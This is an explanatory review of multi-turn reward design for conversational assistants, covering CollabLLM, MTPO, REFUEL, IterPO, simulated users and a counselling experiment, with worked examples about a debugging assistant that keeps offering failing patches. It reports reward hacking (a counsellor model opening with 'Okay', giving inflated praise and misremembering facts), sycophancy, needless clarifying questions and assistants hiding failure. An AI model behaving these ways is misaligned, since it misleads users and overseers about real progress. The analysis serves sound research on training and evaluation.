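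$$\text{MR}(y \mid x, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[\,R^*(x, y, f \mid g)\,\big]$$

CollabLLM calls this the multiturn-aware reward. It is very close to the long-run value $Q^{\pi}$ from the debugging example, but it is estimated by simulation instead of by a judge's forecast. Training still adjusts one reply at a time, but each reply's score now comes from a simulated continuation. CollabLLM holds the history fixed, tries several replies, and compares the conversations that follow, while other methods compare whole finished conversations.

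The conversation's reward $R^*$ has three components:

$$R^* = S(\text{solution}, \text{reference}) - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}$$

The first checks the final solution from the conversation against a reference, for example by running tests on code. The second is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, capped at 1. The third is a score between 0 and 1 from a language model that judges how engaging and interactive the assistant was. For code and mathematics, the penalty per token, $\lambda$, was 0.0005, so the penalty was 0.5 at 1,000 tokens and reached its maximum at 2,000. For documents, $\lambda$ was 0.0001.

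So this reward rests partly on a real result and partly on an impression, and the impression can win. Take two invented coding conversations. One fails, but it is short (500 tokens) and the judge gives it full marks for interactivity:

$$0 - 0.25 + 1 = 0.75$$

The other produces working code after 1,500 tokens of rather dull exchange, which the judge marks at 0.4:

$$1 - 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.65$$

The failed conversation earns more. A developer could prevent this by giving success more weight, but nothing in a long horizon does it automatically.

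*CollabSciReM* (2026), a later paper on scientific conversations, also found that the choice of reward components matters. It reports that a general reward in the style of CollabLLM favoured concise replies, and replaces it with separate scores for conversational quality, scientific rigour and efficiency. Experts found the resulting assistant's replies more novel and less prone to fabrication. Benchmark gains were inconsistent. The general reward did better in several settings, and several differences were no larger than the variation between training runs.

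CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The model was instructed to start with vague requests, make occasional mistakes, and stop once the simulated user was satisfied or the assistant could not help further. In the document task, it was also given the finished article that the simulated user wanted. Each simulation ran for at most two turns after the reply, and the researchers averaged over three simulations. Scoring one candidate reply could therefore take six more assistant replies and six simulated user messages.

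A two-turn window would be enough for the log-file example, since reply B leads to working code one turn later and reply A does not. But if the rewrite took five turns, neither simulated conversation would reach working code within the window. The ranking of the two replies would then depend on the length penalty and the judge's score.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o played the assistant in simulated conversations and wrote several candidate replies at each turn. The researchers used the highest-scoring replies as examples for Llama to imitate, and pairs of high- and low-scoring replies for DPO. In the second, "online" stage, Llama wrote the replies and continued the simulated conversations itself, and the researchers updated it with PPO or another round of DPO. Because the current version of the model generated these conversations, the scores reflected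 its behavior as it changed during training.

### A request to tokenize a file

One example in the CollabLLM paper shows how the rewards differ. The simulated user asks for a Python function that uses the NLTK library to tokenize a text file, or split it into words. The request doesn't specify which tokenizer to use or whether to clean up the text first.

In response A, the untrained model writes complete code straight away, with installation instructions and comments. The code converts everything to lower case, strips punctuation and removes common words such as "the", none of which the user asked for. The simulated user corrects these assumptions in later turns, but the final program still fails because the common words are missing. In response B, CollabLLM first asks about the tokenizer and error handling, and whether the package is installed. It then writes a program that passes all the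 tests.

Wu and colleagues scored both responses with each kind of reward:

- A model judging helpfulness gave A the higher score, because A looked more complete.
- Checking the code immediately gave both zero, since A's code was wrong and B had not written any.
- Adding the length and interactivity components to that immediate check put B slightly ahead.
- The multiturn-aware reward put B far ahead, especially with windows of two or three turns.

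This pattern is what we would expect from the argument about apparent progress. An immediate test of the code would have exposed A's mistake but couldn't have shown that B was better. The researchers chose the example to illustrate their method, so it isn't evidence of how often the pattern occurs.

### Did the longer horizon cause the improvement?

The main results come from conversations with simulated users. BLEU measures how closely the word sequences in the assistant's document match those in the reference article. A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored interactivity.

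| | Llama-3.1-8B | Same model, prompted to ask | CollabLLM, PPO | CollabLLM, online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 38.5 | 36.8 |
| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, documents | 46.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code | 22.0 | 33.7 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
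| Tokens per document conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as average relative gains over the best baseline of 18.5 percent in task performance and 46.3 percent in interactivity across the three tasks. In mathematics, the rise from 12.5 to 16.5 percent is 8 more correct answers out of 200, which could easily be chance, although every trained version did at least slightly better than the prompted one on all three tasks.

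The interactivity gain is much larger but less informative, because training had rewarded something very similar. The judge's instructions reserve the top mark for an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a model that had learned to ask more questions would score well even if its questions were useless. The task scores and the shorter conversations are better evidence that the questions helped.

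None of the systems in the table trained on an immediate reward, so the table doesn't show how much of the effect came from the longer horizon and how much from extra training. The fairest control is a separate experiment on the document task. The researchers kept the components the same and compared a window of zero, meaning no simulated future turns, with windows of one, two and three turns. They also tested two other immediate rewards, the helpfulness judge alone and the task score alone. All the forward-looking versions did better than all the immediate ones on document quality, length and interactivity. Longer windows generally helped, and the researchers chose two turns as a compromise between benefit and computation.

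That is good evidence for looking ahead, at least in one task with one simulated user. But it doesn't settle the objection about judges with foresight, because the helpfulness judge was told to assess the reply in front of it and wasn't asked to predict where the conversation would go. A judge asked to do so might have closed some of the gap without any simulation.

The researchers also tested CollabLLM with 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight turns. Each worked with CollabLLM, the original Llama model or the version prompted to ask questions, without knowing which. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent, and people finished 10.4 percent faster than with the original model. They gave a top rating of 9 or 10 to 56.9 percent of the documents written with CollabLLM, compared with 39.3 percent of those written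 with the original.

One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Ratings of that model also fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two rose. So people may tire of an agreeable assistant over a long conversation, even if each reply seems fine at the time. But no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards, and each assistant had only about 67 users.

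### The cost of asking too often

Wu and colleagues also tested the version trained on code with questions about short stories from the Abg-CoQA dataset. In one story, a child visits the zoo with grandparents, goes home and has dinner with them. The question "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or leaving the child. The model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and otherwise answer it.

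Llama-3.1-8B asked for clarification on 16.3 percent of the ambiguous questions, and CollabLLM did so on 52.8 percent. But CollabLLM answered 72.3 percent of the clear questions directly, compared with 90.4 percent for Llama, so it asked for needless clarification on more than a quarter of them.

CollabLLM's share of right choices rose by 36.6 percentage points on ambiguous questions and fell by 18.1 on clear ones, so it makes more right choices overall only if at least a third of questions are ambiguous. In the Abg-CoQA data used by Li, Wu and Meng (2026) in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 22 percent were. At that rate, the overall share of right choices would fall from about 74 to 68 percent. Wu and colleagues' overall figure goes up because they give the two groups equal weight.

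Li, Wu and Meng propose penalising needless clarifying questions explicitly. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two terms to the reward for a correct final answer. One term is +0.3 if the model asks about an ambiguous question, −0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one, and 0 if it answers a clear question directly.

The other measures how much the user's reply $u$ to the clarifying question actually helped. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer $y^*$ with and without that reply:

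$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid x, u) - \log P(y^* \mid x)$$

If the user's reply doubles the probability, the gain is about 0.69. With a weight of 0.3, this adds about 0.21 to the reward. A vague question adds nothing if the user's answer leaves the probability unchanged.

On 1,952 questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of the ambiguous questions and 26.0 percent of the clear ones. The same model, given only a prompt that let it choose whether to ask, did so more often on clear questions (41.0 percent) than on ambiguous ones (32.9 percent). After imitation training alone, it never asked. CIGAsk is clearly more selective, but it still asks for clarification on roughly one clear question in four, despite a direct penalty for doing so. It also needs someone to label in advance which questions are ambiguous, which is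 easier for a table of company accounts than for someone's half-formed plan.

### Simulated users are too easy to please

All of these methods depend on a language model behaving like a user. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model can do this. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and rank them, then had GPT-4o play each person from a profile that included their background and stated values. They tested the simulated users as judges and conversation partners but did not train an assistant on them.

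Averaged over everyone, the simulations ranked the four models correctly, but they predicted individual preferences poorly. They picked a person's favourite model 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. People's own ratings matched their rankings 68.8 percent of the time. The simulated users also favoured whichever model was listed first, ranking it best in 44.9 percent of trials and the last-listed model best in 7.2 percent.

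Simulated users also behaved differently from real ones in conversation. On a ten-point scale of sycophancy, the simulated users averaged 3.41 and the real ones 1.18. On naturalness, the simulated users averaged 2.27 and the real ones 7.28, because people write in fragments and make mistakes while GPT-4o writes polished paragraphs. With real people, a more sycophantic message from one side predicted a more sycophantic message from the other. When a simulated user became more flattering, the assistant became less so in its next reply. An assistant trained only on simulated users might never encounter conversations in which it and a person encourage each other to pursue a bad plan.

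An over-agreeable simulated user matters most when the reward doesn't check the actual result. If the assistant sends the log-file patch that won't work and the simulated user thanks it and leaves, a judge who reads the transcript may record a success even though the code would fail a test. A helpful simulated user can also distort a reward based on tests by doing part of the assistant's work, for instance by pointing out a mistake that a real user would have missed. The conversation then recovers from the bad reply more often than it would with a real user, so the reward understates the harm.

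Replacing simulated users with real ones would not remove every bias. Participants in PRISM-X rated assistants after whole conversations, but had no outcome to check those conversations against. They gave more sycophantic assistants higher ratings, by 2.25 points out of 100 for each extra point of sycophancy, after controlling for reply length.

The closest thing to a replication of the CollabLLM user study had less encouraging results. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) kept the assistant, judges and training algorithm the same and varied the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary model told to play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was trained on messages that real people had sent to OpenAI's models. They then followed Wu and colleagues' study design with 283 people, who wrote with two assistants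 side by side.

| Simulated user in training | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user learned from people | Wins against the untrained assistant, with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Model that learned from people | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model improved by 20 points out of 100 when tested with the same simulator, but people could not tell it from the untrained assistant. An evaluation that used the training simulator would have missed this. A larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement, whereas a larger simulator of the second kind did.

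This doesn't overturn the CollabLLM result. Suh and colleagues used a smaller assistant, and their training reward came only from model judges, which had no reference solution to check against. Their participants picked the better reply at every turn instead of rating the finished document, so they could have missed a benefit that appeared only at the end. But the second simulator produced a benefit that the same participants noticed, so the method could evidently detect one. On a separate benchmark, the difference between the two assistants was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, so it is hard to say how much a realistic user would matter in the debugging case.

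Role-playing models can drift out of character. A simulated patient with depression may cheer up completely after one kind message, and an assistant in training would then receive a high reward for saying almost anything. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated patients, students and chat partners to stay in character. This cut inconsistencies by more than 55 percent, as judged by another model, though a consistent character can still be unrealistic.

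*MIMESIS*, a project at Meta, goes further and trains a user simulator to be difficult in the ways that people are. The researchers trained it on human conversations, including some in which users had noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They then trained it to reproduce 13 difficult behaviours they had found in those conversations, such as changing the requirements partway through, judging the work by criteria the user never mentioned, or not answering a clarifying question.

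The project also measured how much an easy simulated user can inflate an assistant's score. A customer-service agent built on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 percent of its tasks with real users, but between 82.4 and 84.4 percent when leading commercial models played the user. With simulators trained for this role, its completion rate was within about 10 percentage points of its rate with real users.

Agents trained with the more difficult user scored 29.5 on average, against 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with each of nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. Adding feedback on individual replies raised the average to 31.1. To produce this feedback, the simulator generates a private reaction to each reply, and a second model turns the reaction into advice. Training then makes the wording that fits the advice more likely. However, all nine test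 users were language models, and given what Suh and colleagues found, the lack of a test with real people is a serious gap.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* uses the simulated user's own ratings as the reward. Assistants trained on these ratings did better on a benchmark than those trained on an outside judge's, and needed less computation. However, the reward was the average rating over all turns, and in the log-file example averaging still favoured the patch that was bound to fail.

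### Asking a question and admitting a failure

The double-turn and CollabLLM experiments measured whether an assistant asks before it answers, but not whether it admits that something it tried did not work. Many of CollabLLM's conversations must have given the assistant a chance to admit this, since even the best version got 83.5 percent of the mathematics problems wrong. Wu and colleagues report the final answers, length and interactivity, but not what the assistant told the user when it was stuck.

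The results partly carry over to admissions of failure. Like a clarifying question, an admission of failure looks incomplete but can lead to a better outcome than a reply that looks finished. If simulating the rest of the conversation helps a reward reflect the value of a clarifying question, it could plausibly do the same for an admission of failure, as long as a better approach exists and the simulation runs long enough to reach it.

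Admitting failure is harder than asking a clarifying question in other respects. Asking a question doesn't require the assistant to retract anything, and a simulated user who knows the goal will usually supply the missing information. In the log-file example, no information is missing, and the assistant has to contradict the user and admit that its own patch failed. A model could learn to ask excellent questions at the start and still keep offering patches after the third crash.

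When no solution exists, CollabLLM's reward depends entirely on length and interactivity. Admitting early that the task can't be done would save the user some reading and reduce the length penalty. With the coding value of $\lambda$, the penalty is 0.2 for stopping after 400 tokens and 0.8 for going on to 1,600. But the judge's interactivity score could cancel that 0.6 difference, because the top score goes to an assistant that stays engaged and keeps asking questions, and a plain admission may not seem very engaging. Rewarding an assistant for holding back an answer requires a separate term, which neither experiment has.

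A more recent method shows the same limit from another side. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, kept CollabLLM's document and mathematics tasks but divided the final reward $R$ among the turns. A second model learns from finished conversations which turns tend to go with success and gives each turn a score $s_k$. The turn's share of the reward is then

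$$r_k = R \times \frac{e^{s_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\eta}}$$

where $\eta$ sets how unevenly the shares fall. In one tutoring conversation, the turn that cleared up an ambiguity at the start soon received the largest share, and the method trained better assistants than giving every turn the same reward. In a conversation that recovers, an honest "this isn't working" could earn a large share in the same way. If the final answer is wrong, $R$ is 0 and so is every share, including that of a turn in which the assistant told the user the truth.

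## Training on whole conversations: MTPO, REFUEL and a counselling model

CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating a few turns after it. Other projects have the assistant hold complete conversations during training and base the reward on the finished transcripts. Researchers have tried four ways to set this reward. A judge can choose between two transcripts, a reward model can give each transcript one number, a program can record the price or deal the conversation led to, or a reward model can score every reply separately and average the results. The last method brings back many of the problems of scoring single replies.

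### Choosing between two finished conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which replaces the usual choice between two replies with a choice between two finished conversations that begin the same way. They did this because the value of a reply, such as a clarifying question, can depend on what comes later. A seller's high opening price, for example, can look like a mistake by itself but be part of a good strategy.

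In the log-file example, a rater would compare two finished conversations, one that continued from the extra patch (reply A) and one that continued from the admission (reply B). Suppose the rater prefers whichever ended in working code and, if both or neither did, the shorter one. B's conversation loses only if A's succeeds (a 10 percent chance) and B's fails (a 40 percent chance), so it wins 96 percent of the time. This comparison doesn't require adding up scores for separate replies, so the arbitrary constant that distorted the totals in that example has no effect.

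Training still has to work out which replies deserve the credit. MTPO does this with a Q-function, the usual name in reinforcement learning for the long-run value of an action. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it is

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,P(\text{finished conversation beats one by } \pi') \;\big|\; x, y\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the reply, and $\pi$ is the assistant that continues the conversation after it. The value of the reply is the chance that a judge prefers the resulting conversation to one held by a comparison assistant $\pi'$. Suppose the comparison assistant sends A and B equally often, and when two conversations start with the same reply, each wins half the time. Then the value of B is $0.5 \times 0.96 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.73$, and the value of A is 0.27.

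The comparison assistant starts from the opening message, even when $x$ is already several turns in. A reply that follows a failed patch is therefore compared with conversations in which the first patch may have worked. Both A and B would lose more often as a result, but training depends on the difference between them, so it could still favour the admission.

In MTPO, $\pi'$ is a copy of the assistant that improves as the assistant does. Shani and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the method converges to a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after accounting for the drift penalty.

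The researchers tested MTPO on simulated lessons. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, wrote dialogues in which a teacher explains a topic without knowing how the student prefers to learn. The researchers trained small T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, to play the two roles, and used Gemini's choices between pairs of lessons as preferences. In one sample lesson, the teacher keeps lecturing a student who has asked for a discussion, and finally blames the student. In another, the teacher stops lecturing and tries a discussion. This change comes close to abandoning an approach that isn't working, but the researchers did not count how often the trained teachers made it.

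For comparison, they trained teachers on judgements of single replies. The judge saw two possible replies and was told to consider their effect on the rest of the conversation. In this test, asking the judge to look ahead worked less well than scoring what really followed, a question CollabLLM's experiments had left open. The table shows how often Gemini preferred the first method's lessons in 1,000 comparisons.

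| Comparison | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 93–95% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The MTPO figures are for a variant that compares the assistant with a blend of its current and starting versions. The second row gives a range because two published figures differ slightly. Multi-turn RLHF trains an ordinary reward model on choices between finished lessons, so the first row is the closest to a controlled comparison of single-reply and whole-conversation feedback. The benefit was modest for the smaller model and large for the bigger one.

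A second baseline continued the lesson from each of the two replies, compared the completed lessons, and trained on the results as if each reply were a separate problem. With a smaller model as judge, it won 48.5 percent of comparisons with the baseline that relied on a forecast, while multi-turn RLHF won about 60 percent against either baseline. Shani and colleagues suggest that estimates of a reply's long-run value become biased as the assistant changes during training. That may help explain why continuing the conversation to evaluate a reply worked better in CollabLLM, whose online stage kept generating new continuations with the current model.

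The judge chose between whole lessons but had no result to check. Its instructions describe a good lesson by qualities such as clarity, enthusiasm and encouraging questions, not by whether the student understood, so it could choose a lively lesson that taught nothing.

In another experiment, a simulated car dealer bargained with a customer, and the sale price decided which of two conversations counted as better. MTPO was trained only on these comparisons, yet its average reward was 57.1, close to the 58.4 that ordinary reinforcement learning reached using the prices themselves. Comparisons between conversations can therefore work nearly as well for training as the outcomes, provided that the outcomes decide which conversation is preferred.

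### Practising on one's own mistakes

Conversation-level rewards are less useful if the assistant practises only on conversations that another model began. In the log-file example, such an assistant may never see its own bad patch fail, so it may get no practice at admitting the mistake. Reinforcement learning researchers call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

Gao and colleagues designed their 2024 method, REFUEL, to remove it. The assistant talks to a simulated user and, at a randomly chosen turn, writes two different replies. The assistant and user continue the conversation from each reply to the end, and a reward model scores the two finished conversations, $R$ and $R'$. The difference between the scores estimates the difference in long-run value between the replies. Luck in the later turns may make one pair misleading, but the average over many pairs is right.

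The training step then fits the assistant's probabilities to this relative future reward:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right) \approx R - R'$$

The left side measures how much the update raises the probability of reply $y$ relative to $y'$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. Taking a difference cancels a normalising constant that is hard to calculate. It also lets the developer avoid training a separate model to estimate values, which MTPO needs.

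The log-file example illustrates the averaging, using the same score as before, 1 for success minus 0.05 per reply. In 54 percent of pairs, only B's conversation succeeds, and B scores 1.10 higher than A. In 42 percent, both succeed or both fail, and B scores 0.10 higher because its conversation is shorter. In the other 4 percent, only A's succeeds, and B scores 0.90 lower. The average difference is 0.60, which equals the gap in long-run value. With $\eta = 1$ and an even starting split, one exact update would make the assistant choose B about 65 percent of the time.

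Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B simulating the user. They separately varied whose replies made up the history and whether the reward covered only the last reply or the rest of the conversation. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with the original model's. The table gives the win rates, averaged over the five turns, for REFUEL and three versions of the single-turn algorithm it builds on.

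| | Recorded histories | Assistant's own histories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the last reply only | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Reward for the rest of the conversation | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Each change added two or three points. With 500 test conversations, these differences could be chance, but both changes also helped on average with two other training algorithms. The ranking changed as conversations went on. At the first turn, training on recorded histories with a last-reply reward did best, with a win rate of 60.0 percent compared with REFUEL's 55.2 percent. By the fifth turn, its win rate had fallen to 48.4 percent and REFUEL's had risen to 58.6 percent. REFUEL also overtook the 70-billion-parameter model in the fourth and fifth turns, though the larger model still had a higher average, at 61.2 percent.

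A simpler experiment took the user's messages from existing datasets, so they stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. On one of the two datasets, a version trained on recorded histories with a reward for the rest of the conversation won only 34.4 percent of comparisons with the original model, while REFUEL won 79.6 percent. Lengthening the horizon can evidently make results worse if the assistant is trained on the wrong histories. On the same dataset, the version with the highest reward-model score, 0.93, won 70.4 percent of comparisons, fewer than REFUEL, which scored 0.87. The reward model's scores and GPT-4's judgments therefore favoured different assistants, and neither measured whether the user's problem had been solved.

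MTPO and REFUEL are early examples of multi-turn training. Both papers used models that were small even in 2024, and neither reports results with real users. Later projects also trained models on their own conversations but scored them differently. In *One Model, All Roles*, for example, a single 7-billion-parameter model plays every participant in a social role-play, for up to five turns each, and a GPT-5 judge scores the finished conversation on seven criteria, including whether each participant reached their goal. The resulting model did better than one trained on scores for single utterances, especially at seeking compromise. GPT-5 also judged the final test, so some of the advantage may reflect biases in its scoring. The researchers also report reward hacking, in which the model raised its score without improving, and they added a filter for low-quality turns.

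### Turning many turns back into one

Simulated users are hard to make realistic, and companies can't put real users inside a training loop that needs thousands of new conversations an hour. Companies can instead release an assistant for a few days or weeks, record its conversations and how they ended, and then retrain it. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) call this cycle "batch online" and show that it allows multi-turn training with ordinary single-turn tools. Their method is called IterPO.

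The first step labels every reply in the logs with the reward that came after it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reply sent three turns before a deal worth 1 gets a label of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. The developer then trains a reward model to predict these labels from the conversation so far and the reply. This model in effect estimates $Q^{\pi}$, the long-run value from the debugging example. The developer then runs standard single-turn GRPO with this model as the reward, releases the new assistant, and starts again.

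A classical theorem justifies the shortcut. If, at every point in a conversation, the new assistant's replies have an average $Q^{\pi}$ at least as high as the old assistant's, then the new assistant does at least as well over whole conversations. The optimiser can work on one reply at a time because the reward model already accounts for what tends to happen next. This puts the objection about judges with perfect foresight into practice, by learning the foresight from recorded outcomes. Since the estimates describe the old assistant, the developer has to fit them again after each release.

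Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six simulated negotiations, over four rounds of 400 conversations each. Each negotiation had its own scoring rule, such as the sale price or the points a player earned, and programs checked that both sides had agreed to the deal. IterPO did clearly better than a version of GRPO that rewarded each turn separately at dividing a pool of items (0.70 against 0.58) and in a negotiation between two project partners (0.65 against 0.55). The two methods scored about the same when selling goods at a negotiated price (0.55 against 0.54) and when dividing camping supplies (0.45 against 0.46). IterPO had the highest average of all the methods in five of the six tasks, although each figure is based on only three training runs.

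The reduction shows that most of the difficulty in multi-turn training lies in predicting the long-run value of a reply, rather than in the optimiser. These predictions depend on the logs. If the first version of a debugging assistant always offers another patch, the logs contain no admissions of failure, so the reward model has no examples from which to learn their value. Jiang and colleagues suggest addressing the general problem by prompting the assistant to vary its behaviour during data collection. But these conversations no longer show how the ordinary assistant would have continued, so the estimates need a statistical correction.

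The definition of success also causes problems. In these negotiations, a conversation that ended without a deal received no reward, so an agent that rightly concluded that no acceptable deal existed would score the same as one that bargained badly. The researchers also warn that the method has nothing to learn from if the starting model nearly always walks away. Rewarding real outcomes does not necessarily encourage openness either. In two of the tasks, IterPO's agents learned to reveal their own priorities less often and to make more use of what the other side had told them. This is sensible in bargaining, but it would be a poor habit in an assistant that should tell the user when something has gone wrong.

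### Acceptable replies, unsatisfactory conversation

In a simulation from *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025), optimising the ratings of individual replies made conversations worse overall. Llama-2-7B talked for five turns with another model that played either a child or an expert. The simulated user rated each reply, and a larger model then scored the whole conversation 1 or 0 for whether that kind of user would be satisfied. Some replies encouraged harm in ways that the simulated user accepted one at a time but that made the conversation worse as a whole.

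Rastogi and colleagues used short-term feedback to train a model that could shift between harmlessness and helpfulness. They used the scarce final judgements only to choose the setting for each kind of user, not to retrain the whole assistant, so a developer needs far fewer of them. In a numerical example with 50 parameters, 49 of which short-term data had already fixed, this reduced the number needed by about 98 percent.

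The experiment is small. The comparison methods gave the child and the expert the same setting, so part of the improvement came from tailoring the assistant to the user. The conflict also concerned harmful content, which a judge may notice more easily in the transcript than a reply that hides a failed attempt.

### More turns, same reward model

In October 2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* tested what happens when conversations get longer but the reward model still scores single replies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next message. Their reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists, which were better informed than the crowdworkers' scores used for many early assistants, but it still scored how a reply read.

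The researchers first trained on one reply at a time. At intervals they tested the model on MindEval, a benchmark of ten-turn conversations with simulated patients, in which a model judge gives marks from 1 to 6. In a second run, they added penalties that changed as training went on. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of replies with their scores, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could propose a new penalty. A judge then checked every reply against the current list:

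$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

| Training on single replies | MindEval peak | Average, steps 150–200 | Final | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |

When training used the reward model alone, its score kept rising after the MindEval result had started to fall. The mark for natural, unrepetitive communication fell most, from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 near the end. About 60 percent of replies eventually began with "Okay". Some replies looked attentive but got the facts wrong. When a patient described meeting their wife for ice cream after her dentist's appointment, the model asked what she had been like on that first date. The language model that wrote the penalties was also the MindEval judge, which could have favoured the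 second run, but two other judges gave that run at least as large an advantage.

Baldo and colleagues then tried multi-turn training. Each practice conversation started from a real one, and the assistant exchanged messages with a simulated patient for up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation up to that point, and the conversation's reward was the average of those scores.

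There was some reason to expect this to help, because the assistant now had to continue from its own earlier replies, an approach that REFUEL's results support. The reward model could also see those replies, so it might have given a lower score to a reply that began with "Okay" after three others had. But the curves looked much as they had before. MindEval results rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. With evolving penalties, MindEval results stayed high. The direction of the difference is clear, but its size is uncertain because the paper shows the multi-turn results only as curves.

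The multi-turn run produced 13 penalties, including some for habits that had also appeared in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once and offering the patient a choice between ready-made interpretations. Two were for unearned or inflated praise, such as calling an idea "perfect" when the patient had only agreed to something minor. Such praise creates an appearance of progress because it suggests that the patient has reached an insight, whether or not anything has changed.

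The log-file scores help explain why averaging didn't solve the problem. Suppose every conversation has four replies and those in A's conversation all score 1.2. B's opening admission scores 0.4, so its three later replies would have to average about 1.47 for the two conversations to tie. An average can therefore reward an admission, but only if the reward model scores the later replies higher because the assistant changed course. That won't happen if it scores a fourth useless patch as highly as working code.

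Better training data for the reward model wasn't enough either. In a further single-turn experiment, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed one of the bad habits. The new reward model was 78.6 percent accurate on test comparisons, against 78.5 percent for the old one, and the assistant learned to exploit it too, mostly through different habits.

Evolving penalties are a more promising correction because they change what gets rewarded. In the log-file example, one penalty on A's conversation for presenting another doomed patch as a fix would lower its average from 1.2 to 0.7, below the 0.8 for B's original two-reply conversation. But the model that writes the penalties also works from the text, so it could miss a failure the transcript doesn't show.

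Two of the multi-turn penalties could also discourage honesty by accident. One applies to a counsellor who comments on where the conversation is going, and its examples include "I'd like to change direction". The other applies to excessive hedging. Both are reasonable responses to padded counselling replies, but they could penalise a debugging assistant for telling the user that an approach has failed and that it's time to try something else.

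The contrast with MTPO and REFUEL suggests that the number of turns matters less than what the score measures. Those two methods judged finished conversations, so a weak-looking reply could earn credit for a better ending. The counselling reward scored each reply separately and averaged the scores. Training on more turns gave the assistant practice with its own conversation histories, but gave the reward model no information about whether the patient was better off. The comparison is limited because the tasks and models differ, and REFUEL's two rounds of training may have been too few to expose its reward model's weaknesses. Baldo and colleagues did not include the most useful control, a counsellor trained on one score for the finished conversation. Such a counsellor could probably still exploit that score if it came from a model reading the transcript, as the reward hacking in *One Model,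 All Roles* suggests.

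## Shopping advice rated after the purchase

A shopper soon finds out whether a new television has the right resolution, whereas the counselling reward model had no information on whether a patient had got better. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shop to test hindsight feedback, in which the rater judges the assistant after learning how the purchase turned out. The experiment is closely relevant to admissions of failure because sometimes the honest reply is that nothing in the shop meets the shopper's need.

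### A shop with hidden features

In each scenario, a shopper chooses among three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. Each product has a price and eight features. The assistant has a list of the features, with some entries missing. The shopper has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, but sees at most the prices, so they have to ask the assistant whether a product meets it. The shopper then buys one product or nothing.

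The researchers scored each result with a utility measure:

- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- 1 if it has the feature and the shopper has no concern about price
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the shopper does care about price

If nothing in the shop is suitable, the assistant's best possible score is 0, which it can get by telling the shopper so, whereas a false recommendation scores −1.

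The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It made the purchase and gave feedback by choosing which of two stores had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each assistant and trained with both PPO and DPO.

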